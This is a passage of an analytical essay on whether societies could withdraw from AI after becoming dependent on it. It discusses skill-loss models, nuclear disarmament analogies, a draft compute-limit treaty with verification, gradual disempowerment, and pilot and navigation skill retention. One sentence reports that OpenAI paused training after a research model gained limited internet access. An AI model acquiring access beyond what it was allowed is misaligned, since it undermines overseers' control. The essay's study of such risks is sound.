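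A temporary increase in AI's value can leave a population permanently reliant on it. In another set of simulations, few people used AI at first, and its value was 0.6. Lambiotte raised the value to 1.2 for a while, as a period of low prices might, and then returned it to 0.6. If people reconsider once a week, a 15-week increase had no lasting effect in any of 20 runs, while a 17-week increase left the population relying on AI in every run. When people lost skill four times more slowly, the increase had to last about 37 weeks to have this effect. So an AI company that sold its product cheaply for a few months could keep its customers after raising the price, even if they had been better off without it.

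These simulations assumed that people choose between the two ways of working at random 2% of the time. These random choices make return easier, because they keep supplying new holdouts, but they also make adoption easier. They shrink the range of *b* in which both states are stable from between 0.32 and 1 to between 0.48 and 0.82.

The range would also shrink if skilled people got more out of AI than unskilled people. In one version of the model, the range narrowed from 0.24 to 0.05 when AI-assisted work gained 0.4 for each unit of the user's skill. That version seems closer than the main one to how programmers use AI today, since someone has to notice when the code is wrong. It may become less realistic as AI needs less checking.

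### When AI is better than the experts

The results above assume AI that is worse than an expert. If AI is better than an expert (*b* above 1), even a holdout who regains all her skill earns less than the AI users around her, so nobody returns voluntarily for long. A society that wanted to give up such AI would have to forbid it or make it more expensive.

A tax meant to make people give up AI has to be much higher once they depend on it. If AI-assisted work is worth 1.5 and *r* is 0.4, a tax slightly above 0.5 would have stopped experts from adopting AI. Once they have lost their skills, the tax has to be about 1.2 before they go back to working unaided. After they have relearned the job, the government could lower the tax to just above 0.5, but could never remove it. A ban would also have to stay in place, because people who relearned their jobs under it would go straight back to AI worth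 1.5 once it was lifted. They would keep working unaided if AI were worth only 0.6.

The seller can exploit the same gap, since it can raise its price a long way before dependent customers leave. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) models this for a country that buys AI agents from a supplier and later has to renew the contract. The country's own capability in the next period depends on how much of the work its people do now. As that capability fades, the country loses bargaining power, and the agents can become harder to drop than they were to adopt.

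*b* measures only what AI is worth to the person using it. A government might want to withdraw AI with a *b* of 1.5 because it is dangerous to everyone else, but the people in Lambiotte's model ignore that danger.

People can return when *b* is above 1 only if AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce it, for instance because it all looks alike. Lambiotte represents this crowding by replacing *b* with *b* − *cx*, which raises the threshold of return by *c*. With *c* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.8, the threshold becomes 1.09. AI worth 1.05 to its first user would then be worth only 0.45 to each person if everyone used it, so some people would go on working unaided. Crowding could happen in advertising or fiction, but it is harder to imagine in accounting, where clients don't mind if their tax forms resemble other people's.

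In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) independently built a similar model that included crowding from the start. They first assumed that everyone has the population's average skill, and found that both states were stable when AI's worth was between 0.33 and 0.92. When they gave each person their own skill level, with *r* at about 1, the range shrank to between 0.79 and 0.96. People who work unaided stay skilled even when the average falls, so their work remains worth copying. Lambiotte's simple formula gives a threshold of 0.75 for the same case without random experiments. This agreement between the two models is reassuring about the mathematics, but it isn't evidence that real people behave this way.

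When people rarely switch between using AI and working without it, return is easier, but the population splits: some stay experts while others lose nearly all their skill. Frigerio and colleagues also found that making AI's output more varied makes return harder, because it removes the crowding that pushes people away from AI. In their example, cutting the overlap between AI outputs by 60% lowered the threshold of return from 0.79 to 0.65 and hardly changed the threshold of adoption. If people keep enough of their skill while using AI, the two thresholds merge and the lock-in disappears.

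The paper also cites blind comparisons in which AI did better than people on structured tasks and worse on open-ended ones. The value of *b* therefore varies by task, and a profession might voluntarily go back to doing some of its work without AI but never the rest.

Krakauer's *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) models a single user whose competence and reliance on a tool affect each other, and finds a similar gap between the point of adoption and the point of return. A population version also has two stable states, one in which nearly everyone hands the task over and one in which nearly everyone can do it. Making skills harder to acquire narrows the gap and eventually closes it, but only because competence is then low whatever happens.

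### A sharp threshold at 0.85?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a much gloomier conclusion. They argue that human skill collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85% of expert ability, and that people can hardly ever get it back. Their model tracks skill, *H*, and the share of work that people hand to AI, *D*, when AI has ability *K*:

rate of change of *H* = *a*(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *fHD*

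rate of change of *D* = *g*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *pD*²(1 − *D*)

In the first equation, people gain skill by doing the work and lose it by handing the work over. In the second, people hand over more work when AI is better than they are, and when others do the same. The most important difference from Lambiotte's model, in which beginners learn fastest, is the factor (*H* + 0.01), which makes people with little skill learn very slowly. Real learning probably combines both patterns, since a beginner may pick up simple tasks in a week but can't start on advanced ones without the basics.

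In simulations, average skill stayed above 0.80 while *K*, the AI's ability, was below 0.80. It was 0.59 at a *K* of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90, and 0.05 at 0.95. The equations by themselves, however, put the threshold at *K* = 1, and people who start with a skill of 0.95 and hand over almost nothing stay close to full skill for any *K* below that. The threshold of 0.85 comes from simulations of 100 people with random noise, who all started with a skill of about 0.8, so AI with an ability of 0.85 was already better than most of them on the first day. The threshold therefore probably depends heavily on where people start. Park and colleagues also claim that AI with a broader scope lowers the threshold, but neither equation contains a term for scope.

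The claim that the loss is almost irreversible is weaker still. In one passage, they estimate that people with no skill would need about 2,000 time units without AI to get back to half of full skill, but elsewhere they give 77.8. Solving their first equation with *D* at 0 gives about 92. The 2,000 figure seems to come from assuming that learning stays as slow as it is at the very start, when it speeds up as people improve. With their usual settings, people who hand over everything lose half their skill in about 23 units, so recovery takes roughly four times as long as the loss. That would be bad, but much shorter than the "centuries" they say a society would need after ten years of dependence.

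Their calibration can't rescue these predictions. They estimated the rate of forgetting in four fields, in each case from a single figure:

- The 17% gap in the Turkish students' exam scores became a rate of 0.047 per session. But the students had missed some learning, which is different from forgetting.
- The 21% fall in detection among Polish endoscopists became 0.02 per week, as if lost skill explained all of it.
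- For satellite navigation, they turned a correlation between use and spatial memory into a decline of about 30% over three years.
- For pilots, they treated the 38% who failed certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill in the average pilot.

The model can always match one figure by adjusting one rate, so it would have fitted these figures whatever they had been. Park and colleagues admit this and offer school mathematics scores as the main test of the model. They used 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. With only three adjustable numbers, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in the scores.

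This fit gives the model only limited support. The share of each country's people who used the internet stood in for how much work pupils handed over, and the data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The three numbers are the same for every country, so the model presumably starts each country from its own 2003 score. If so, much of the fit comes from countries that did well in 2003 mostly doing well later. The average score in richer countries fell by 11 points from 2003 to 2018 and by another 17 by 2022, after the pandemic had closed schools. No country took the internet away, so the scores are no test of whether skills come back.

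Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a "model-derived hypothesis". They measured *K* by comparing AI's exam results with those of experts, and GPT-4's value was 0.86 in March 2023. If both the threshold and this measure were right, the collapse would have been under way for more than three years.

Their results on practice are more plausible because they depend less on the exact threshold. With *K* at 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their work without AI raised their final skill from 0.16 to 0.31. In a separate set of simulations, making AI unavailable at random a quarter of the time raised it from 0.13 to 0.35. These gains are large, but they start from very low skill and still leave people with about a third of an expert's skill.

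### Losing what everyone knows

A population might also lose its shared general knowledge. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a difficult case learns about the patient and adds slightly to what all doctors know, but she gets almost none of the benefit of that addition. If AI tells her what is wrong with the patient, she has less reason to study, and general knowledge stops growing.

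General knowledge also goes out of date, because new diseases and treatments keep appearing. If *X* measures how accurate it is, then

1/(next period's *X*) = 1/(*X* + what people add) + how much the world has changed

When *X* is very small, the effort needed to keep it steady is proportional to *X*², while the effort people choose to make is proportional to *X* raised to the power ε/2. Here ε is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. If ε is above 4, the effort people make shrinks faster than the effort needed as *X* falls, and a society with little knowledge loses the rest. If ε is 4, people would cut their effort by about a third if the reward fell by 10%.

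Whether withdrawal works depends largely on ε. If ε is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but a society that suspends AI recovers as long as it has any general knowledge left. If ε is above 4, the society recovers only if its general knowledge is still above a certain minimum. Below that minimum, it could lose its remaining knowledge even if it switched off AI completely. When ε is above 4, sufficiently accurate AI would eventually push any society below the minimum, however much it knew at the start.

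Acemoglu and colleagues therefore propose suspending AI until knowledge recovers and then permanently limiting how accurate its advice can be. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, says in a summary that this two-phase policy is generally necessary, but in the paper's model a society with enough knowledge can skip the suspension. Policies in the model are ranked by average welfare over an endless future, so losses during a suspension do not affect the ranking. Those losses may be the main concern for a country deciding whether it can withdraw from AI.

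Nobody has measured ε, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not try to fit the model to data. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) make this one of their main objections in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. They also consider the remedy politically infeasible and prefer better ways of collecting and sharing what people know. The best evidence they find for the model is that questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. But programmers may have moved their discussions somewhere private, or used the time they saved to solve harder problems and publish the answers.

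Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. The main version does assume this, and the assumption is a poor one in mathematics, where AI can check its own results. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues add AI-generated knowledge and find that knowledge then falls to a low level without disappearing. A country that withdrew AI would lose this source of new knowledge, though it could keep whatever people had written down and understood.

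Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that everyone in the model is the same age and learns only for immediate personal benefit. Real societies have older experts who teach and who care about their field's future. Even a few of them would keep adding to general knowledge after beginners stopped, which would keep it from falling to zero. This is a good objection to the complete collapse in the model, but it holds only while enough beginners become experts.

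### What the models leave out

Most of these models leave out teaching. In Lambiotte's model, a lone holdout relearns as quickly as someone surrounded by experts, whereas in Henrich's model of skill loss the number of learners matters. Lambiotte's threshold of return is therefore too high for a profession that has lost its teachers, and probably too low for one with good training colleges, where people could relearn faster and wouldn't have to earn a living from their work while they were still bad at it.

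The people in Lambiotte's model also can't plan. If AI is worth 0.6 times as much as an expert's work and relearning time is five weeks, someone who gave up AI for good would have gained more in total after about 11 weeks than if they had kept using it. Many people would accept that if they understood it, so this lock-in depends on nobody looking three months ahead. But with a relearning time of five years, it would take 11 years to come out ahead, and few people could wait that long. When AI is worth more than an expert's work, someone who gives it up never comes out ahead.

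Foresight doesn't fully prevent overuse of AI either. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models people who value their own future skill but still use AI too much, because they ignore how losing that skill weakens society's ability to check AI's output and train the next generation. They also fear falling behind other users, so each keeps using a lot of AI even though all of them would prefer everyone to use less.

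In Lambiotte's model, people change one at a time, and the first to leave AI do worse than everyone around them. The model doesn't include laws. A government could remove the disadvantage of going first within its country by making everyone stop together, and it could pay people while they retrain. These models are therefore more informative about whether people would return to unaided work on their own than about whether a determined government could make that happen.

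Finally, AI could help people relearn. The tutoring chatbot in the Turkish experiment suggests that AI can at least assist practice without replacing it. If AI tutors doubled the speed of relearning, *r* would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and Lambiotte's threshold of return would rise from 0.32 to 0.49. A country could keep the tutors while it withdrew AI from the work, unless its reason for withdrawing AI also applied to the tutors.

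## Agreeing to withdraw and holding to it: nuclear weapons and AI

A government can make everyone within its borders give up AI, but it can't make other countries do the same. If a rival keeps its AI, or gives it up and secretly starts again, a country that stopped in good faith may feel forced to restart. Tokugawa Japan didn't face this problem because it had no serious foreign rival. Nuclear weapons are a better guide, since a few countries have given them up while others kept theirs, and the basic physics is available in any university library.

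### Whether nuclear weapons can be uninvented

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, contrary to common opinion. They reasoned that building a bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as physics. The physics will survive in print, but if nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for about two generations, much of the tacit knowledge would die with the last people who had it. A country that then wanted a bomb would have to reinvent it, even if it had the old drawings.

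Their first evidence is that the original physicists badly underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the bomb's theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, and much of the extra work was engineering that the physicists hadn't foreseen.

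Countries that tried to copy a bomb also found it hard. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war they helped write a manual from memory. Britain still took five years to build its own bomb, longer than the Americans had taken to invent theirs. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan a proven design, and Pakistan needed several more years to master it. Iraq had plenty of money, foreign equipment and published research, but it had not built a bomb by 1991, after roughly fifteen years of trying. An Israeli air raid had destroyed its route to plutonium, but it was also short of skilled people.

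MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said their computer models were only approximations, and that they relied on judgement they had built up by working with older designers and testing real weapons. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to say this. But the minority who favoured a ban agreed that tacit knowledge mattered.

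MacKenzie and Spinardi raise the main objections to their argument themselves. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, which spares later programmes a lot of doubt. People in the nuclear power industry and some other trades have related skills, and a crude weapon might need much less expertise than the weapons in the historical record. That record is also hard to interpret, because nearly every country had to produce its own nuclear material, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Moving from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb seems to have depended less on tacit knowledge, since three of the four countries that followed the United States did it faster.

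They therefore conclude only that the need for tacit knowledge acts like friction, which slows a restart and might give other countries time to notice it. Disarmament would still require tight control of nuclear material and governments that no longer wanted the weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, goes further and argues that countries would have to dismantle the whole system around the weapons, including its institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons.

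### Fogbank

The United States later tested part of this argument unintentionally. Fogbank is a material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. The government made it in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s, and then dismantled all the production facilities except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. The agency had kept few records of how to make the material, and almost everyone who knew had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the office that audits the US government for Congress.

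The agency saw the danger and had a sensible plan to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop another material in case Fogbank proved too difficult. But the new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning the process. The agency also moved money away from the pilot plant. It put off work on the alternative material because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. An internal review of an earlier warhead programme had already warned that this assumption is often wrong.

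In March 2007 the agency found problems with its final batches. It finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing production and $23 million to the alternative material. The other $24 million kept an assembly plant and its technicians ready during the delay.

GAO blames much of this on management, and points out that the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long as the plant's opening. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that poor planning mattered at least as much as the loss of trained staff. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* adds that the problem had served as an argument for designing new warheads, although the agency only needed to give Fogbank some priority to restart production. These criticisms seem right, but lost knowledge still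 contributed to the delay. The late opening did so much damage because the staff needed that time to relearn the process.

The Fogbank case supports the idea of friction, but suggests that it is fairly weak when a rich government wants something badly. The United States needed about eight years to plan the work, build a plant and recover one material. The $69 million was about 2% of the programme's estimated cost in 2009. However, the rest of the American weapons industry was still running. A country that had closed all its laboratories and plants would have to recover many such processes at once.

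### South Africa

South Africa gave up its entire nuclear arsenal, which by the end of the 1980s consisted of six bombs and part of a seventh. Building it cost about $200 million over ten years, according to Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that took the bombs apart. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling in February 1990, and it was essentially complete by the end of June 1991. In July South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons.

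The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent its first inspectors only afterwards, in November 1991, to check South Africa's nuclear material. De Klerk didn't reveal that there had been any bombs until March 1993. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* reports that inspections between April and August of that year confirmed the bombs had been destroyed.

The IAEA took 21 months to check South Africa's uranium, using many years of operating records to compare what had gone into the enrichment plant with what had come out. Checking the weapons was harder. Kelley (2023), a former inspector who took part, reports in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that South Africa had already destroyed most of the records along with the bombs. South African History Online says the government destroyed about 12,000 documents, and mentions a later explanation that it wanted to stop any successor from rebuilding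 the weapons.

When a country gives up a technology, destroying its records makes a restart harder, but it also makes it harder to convince others that the country has stopped. Kelley's first lesson for future disarmament is to keep the evidence until inspectors have analysed it.

Even good evidence that a country has given up its nuclear programme may not be enough to win other countries' trust. By 2003 the IAEA had thoroughly documented that Iraq no longer had a nuclear programme, and the United States and its allies invaded anyway. South Africa was trusted much more. It could even keep its highly enriched uranium, provided the IAEA could go on checking it. South Africa therefore still has the material that is hardest to make, so it could restart its programme faster than one might expect from the destruction of its documents. But inspectors would probably notice if the uranium went missing.

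Stumpf says South Africa gave up its bombs mainly because the threat that had led it to build them had ended. Up to 50,000 Cuban soldiers had been stationed in Angola, and the government feared an attack backed by the Soviet Union. Once that danger eased, the bombs were a liability because they stood in the way of normal relations with other countries. Stumpf had been an official under that government, and so had reason to leave out less flattering motives, such as not wanting the next government to have the bombs. Whatever the motives, South Africa no longer faced a rival it wanted to deter. Nobody there needed the bombs for their daily work, so the case is more useful as evidence about trust than about dependence.

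### Why AI would be easier to restart

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without knowing how it was trained, and the file works as well after fifty years in storage as on the first day. The difficulties that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe would therefore hardly slow a country that wanted to bring back a model it already had.

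Copies of a model are also very hard to account for. A careful inspector can detect a theft of uranium because some is missing from the store, but copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged. A government could delete its models in front of inspectors from every other country and still be unable to prove that it had kept no copy.

Some models can no longer be fully withdrawn. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a capable model, DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI published those of another, gpt-oss-120B. Anyone could download them. Governments might stop companies from offering these models to the public, but they couldn't find every copy.

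*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that better algorithms and data also keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. If this continued in secret during a ban, restarting would take less computing every year. Restarting a nuclear weapons program should instead get harder over time, because the experts retire.

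Building a new frontier model probably does take tacit knowledge, since it requires large teams to run enormous and fragile training jobs, and a long halt would erode some of that knowledge. But AI companies are already handing parts of this work to AI. A stored model, unlike a retired bomb designer, could be copied and restarted with its abilities intact, so it might be able to teach the next generation of engineers or do much of the job itself.

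Training the strongest AI models is much easier to monitor than possession of a model file. It takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are difficult to hide. Inspectors could therefore track chips as nuclear inspectors track uranium, at least for as long as strong AI needs a lot of them.

### A draft treaty for a halt

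Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have based a detailed draft treaty on this. They fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it. The treaty sets out how such a prohibition, which might last for decades, could work.

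The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model. The limits count the total number of arithmetic operations in training:

| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and training gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would ban training more models on that scale.

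To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and put under inspection every cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. By a rough calculation, someone with a hidden cluster of 16 H100s running at half their rated speed could train a weak model using 10^22 operations in a week or two, but would need two to four years to reach the main limit of 10^24.

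This margin depends on training methods staying roughly as they are. If researchers found a way to reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, the hidden cluster would need only a few months. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could do this, but leaves open which research to ban. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the scheme, since a few people can develop an algorithm in an ordinary office.

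Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many of the ideal tools for checking such agreements don't exist yet. They think physical access, such as letting inspectors into data centres, can often make up for this. South Africa's case gives their view some support, because its openness after 1993 helped the IAEA settle questions that couldn't be settled from the surviving documents. But South Africa wanted people to believe its account, while the United States and China would each be letting a rival's inspectors into facilities it considers vital to its security.

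The ban largely exempts AI systems already in use. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current AI applications that are safe, and inspectors would check whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. The treaty would be far easier to accept because people would keep the tools they rely on. But it wouldn't reduce their dependence on AI, and they could keep losing skills throughout the halt by relying on the permitted models.

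Extending the treaty to full withdrawal would be much harder. Inspectors could see whether a data centre was serving millions of people, so a government could probably end mass use of the strongest models. But a small team could run an open-weight model on a few chips, far below any limit inspectors could enforce. A country that gave up AI completely would have to accept that some people abroad, and probably some of its own citizens, were still using it.

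The proposal would also have to cover nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They admit that the treaty would mean giving up real benefits and the American lead, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. In November 2025, they believed the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that progress in AI could make it less effective.

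### Talks, chips and pauses in 2026

By December 2026 the United States and China were talking about AI, but they had announced nothing resembling this treaty. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but neither side's statement contained anything that an inspector could check. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account said AI should stay "always under human control".

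Meanwhile, the United States was tightening its chip controls. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, which let them use Nvidia chips without importing them. Since 19 November, data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have needed American licences for advanced chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in a note that month. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

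If Moonshot is right, control over chips can slow AI development considerably, as the draft treaty assumes. But the United States is using that control to hold back a rival while American companies continue developing AI. This could make a joint halt harder to achieve. China has more reason to develop its own chip industry if it can't rely on foreign chips, and having more chip makers would make the treaty harder to enforce.

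A company can pause its own AI work much faster than two governments can agree on a pause. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in August 2026. It paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

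The pauses applied to development, so they didn't take a working tool away from customers. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o and the Pentagon's removal of Claude did take tools away from users, and both met resistance. Stopping development seems much easier than stopping use. But the development pauses lasted two weeks at most, and OpenAI could end them at any time. They are weak evidence of whether a company would accept a twenty-year halt, during which it would have no better product to sell.

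### Whether people could still demand a reversal

Rival countries can't agree to withdraw from AI unless somebody in each one pushes for it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary people may lose the power to do so, even if no AI system ever tries to seize control.

Governments and companies serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more, which is that states and firms can't function without human work. Around 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and workers spend their wages on things they want. States tax those wages, and need people to staff their offices and armies.

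If AI does most of this work, the pressure to look after people weakens. A strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers with software. A state that gets its money from taxing AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. Companies that gain from AI can spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion, which helps them gain more. Any firm or country that limits its use of AI to protect its people risks losing to those that don't.

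People would have the most leverage to preserve the option of withdrawing from AI early on, when it has done little harm and few of them want to give it up. By the time many of them want to, the reliance that worries them would have weakened their bargaining position. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people and firms to stop investing in human skills as soon as they think AI will take over a job. People could therefore lose the ability to work without AI at the same time as they lose the political power to insist on doing so.

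*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) reasonably criticises this scenario for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment would probably cause unrest, and it would leave people with less money to spend on the products that AI companies help to make. Either could slow AI down well before people became powerless. But an interruption is different from a withdrawal, because a recession might stop companies from building new data centres without persuading anyone to switch off the old ones.

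Political power also doesn't depend only on work. Retired people produce little for the economy, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to upset them. Germany's anti-nuclear movement succeeded through protests and elections, though hardly any of its members worked in a reactor. Norway has remained a democracy while its government has earned a great deal from oil. These examples suggest that strong institutions can survive when a state needs its citizens' labour less, but they don't settle the matter, because every state so far has still needed many other people to work, pay taxes and serve in the police and army.

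In 2026 people still had most of this leverage, since few executives reported that AI had changed employment at their firms. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a law that lets voters order a withdrawal would be much easier to pass now than after AI has taken over most jobs. People would still have to be willing to enforce it when companies and officials who rely on AI object.

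## Measures that would keep withdrawal possible, and what pilots and navigators show

A law that lets voters order a withdrawal from AI won't help much if nobody can do the work without it. Keeping that ability takes time and money every year, and most of the benefit comes only if the withdrawal happens. Airlines, the US Navy and Sweden have tried to preserve an older way of working after most people stopped using it.

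### Airline pilots

Airline pilots usually fly by hand only around take-off and landing. For the rest of the flight an autopilot steers, and a flight computer keeps track of the route. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged about 17,800 flying hours. The pilots flew an arrival, a landing approach and an abandoned landing in a simulator, with varying levels of automation.

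The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer) turned off. Without these aids, the pilots strayed off course during the arrival in only one of 48 attempts, but they missed their assigned speeds and heights more often than with full automation.

The thinking that goes with hand-flying was much worse. None of the pilots ever practised navigating by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, and when they had to do it, only one avoided significant errors. Nearly all could still tune in a beacon and fly to it, but many didn't keep checking the chart and working out what came next. Seven misjudged the point where they should abandon the landing, and three flew lower than the chart allowed. The researchers also made instruments fail without the usual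 warnings. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots came close enough to stalling to set off an alarm, and half set it off at least four times.

Nobody had tested these pilots before they got used to automation, so some may never have performed much better. But those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. This fits the researchers' explanation that pilots keep these skills by following what the computer is doing, and lose them if they just let it run.

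Hand-flying skills also decline without practice. *Flying the Needles* (2016) measured how precisely 126 randomly chosen airline pilots could follow an approach path by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. This doesn't conflict with the study by Casner and colleagues, which counted only large deviations, because a pilot who is out of practice can be less precise and still land safely.

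Regulators have mostly responded with advice. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, urged them to have pilots practise flying by hand. A government audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2016), found that the FAA hadn't checked whether pilots were flying by hand any more than before, according to AVweb's *FAA Rapped On Pilot Skills*. Two of the nine airlines the auditors visited discouraged hand flying in normal conditions, PBS reported.

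The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least occasionally. It warns against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The advice isn't binding, but American rules require training in certain hand-flown manoeuvres, including flying without reliable airspeed readings, which caused Casner's pilots so much trouble. The European Union's regulator, EASA, also leaves practice voluntary in its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), and is more cautious than the FAA about practice on normal flights.

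There is little evidence that these policies work, and nobody seems to have measured pilots' skills before and after them. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that a training official at the International Air Transport Association thinks compulsory training in recovering from a loss of control has made flying safer, but this is only an opinion. In Casner's study, pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. The researchers suggest that these pilots may have rehearsed only a few familiar failures. In a test of 30 pilots described by the Flight Safety Foundation, average grades were well below the FAA's standard, although about three quarters of the pilots said they often practised basic instrument flying.

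Some pilots also avoid practising. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of just over twenty airlines, 30% of which admitted knowing little about how well their pilots fly by hand. Respondents said that many airlines discourage or forbid practice on passenger flights, and that pilots fear monitoring software will flag small deviations. They also said that less experienced pilots practise less, though these are probably the pilots who need it most.

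### Celestial navigation in the US Navy

The US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation after satellite navigation made it seem unnecessary, but later decided to bring it back. Celestial navigation means working out a ship's position by using a sextant to measure the height of the sun, moon and stars above the horizon. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the Navy stopped teaching it to officers in university programmes in 2000 and at the Naval Academy in 2006. *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (Military Times, 2015) dates the Academy's decision to the late 1990s, perhaps because the Academy dropped the full course then but kept some shorter lessons.

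The Navy brought the training back for ships' navigators in 2011, according to Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation*, and the Academy resumed it in 2015. One officer told a newspaper that the problem with relying on computers was that "there's no backup". Arneson points out that ships are more likely to lose satellite navigation through electrical faults or broken satellites than through the cyber attacks that news reports emphasised.

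The restored lessons take up three hours of an existing course, and nearly 600 students also get some practice on summer cruises. Three hours won't make anyone a good navigator, but the lessons cost almost nothing and keep some teachers and teaching materials in use, so the Navy could expand the training fairly quickly if it had to.

The Navy could restart easily because it hadn't waited long. Many officers who had learned celestial navigation before 2000 must still have been serving. Some people had also kept using it for pleasure, and the Academy's sailing team navigated by the stars in an ocean race. The Coast Guard Academy dropped the subject for an even shorter time, from 2005 to 2008, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

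### Cash in Sweden

Sweden is trying to preserve the whole network that makes cash useful. Shops have to accept it, banks have to hand it out and somebody has to drive it around the country. In 2025 only 5% of Swedes had used cash for their latest purchase in a shop, down from 40% fifteen years earlier, according to *Payments Report 2026* (March 2026) from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. Seven in ten households said they could manage without cash, but a cyber attack or a power failure could stop electronic payments.

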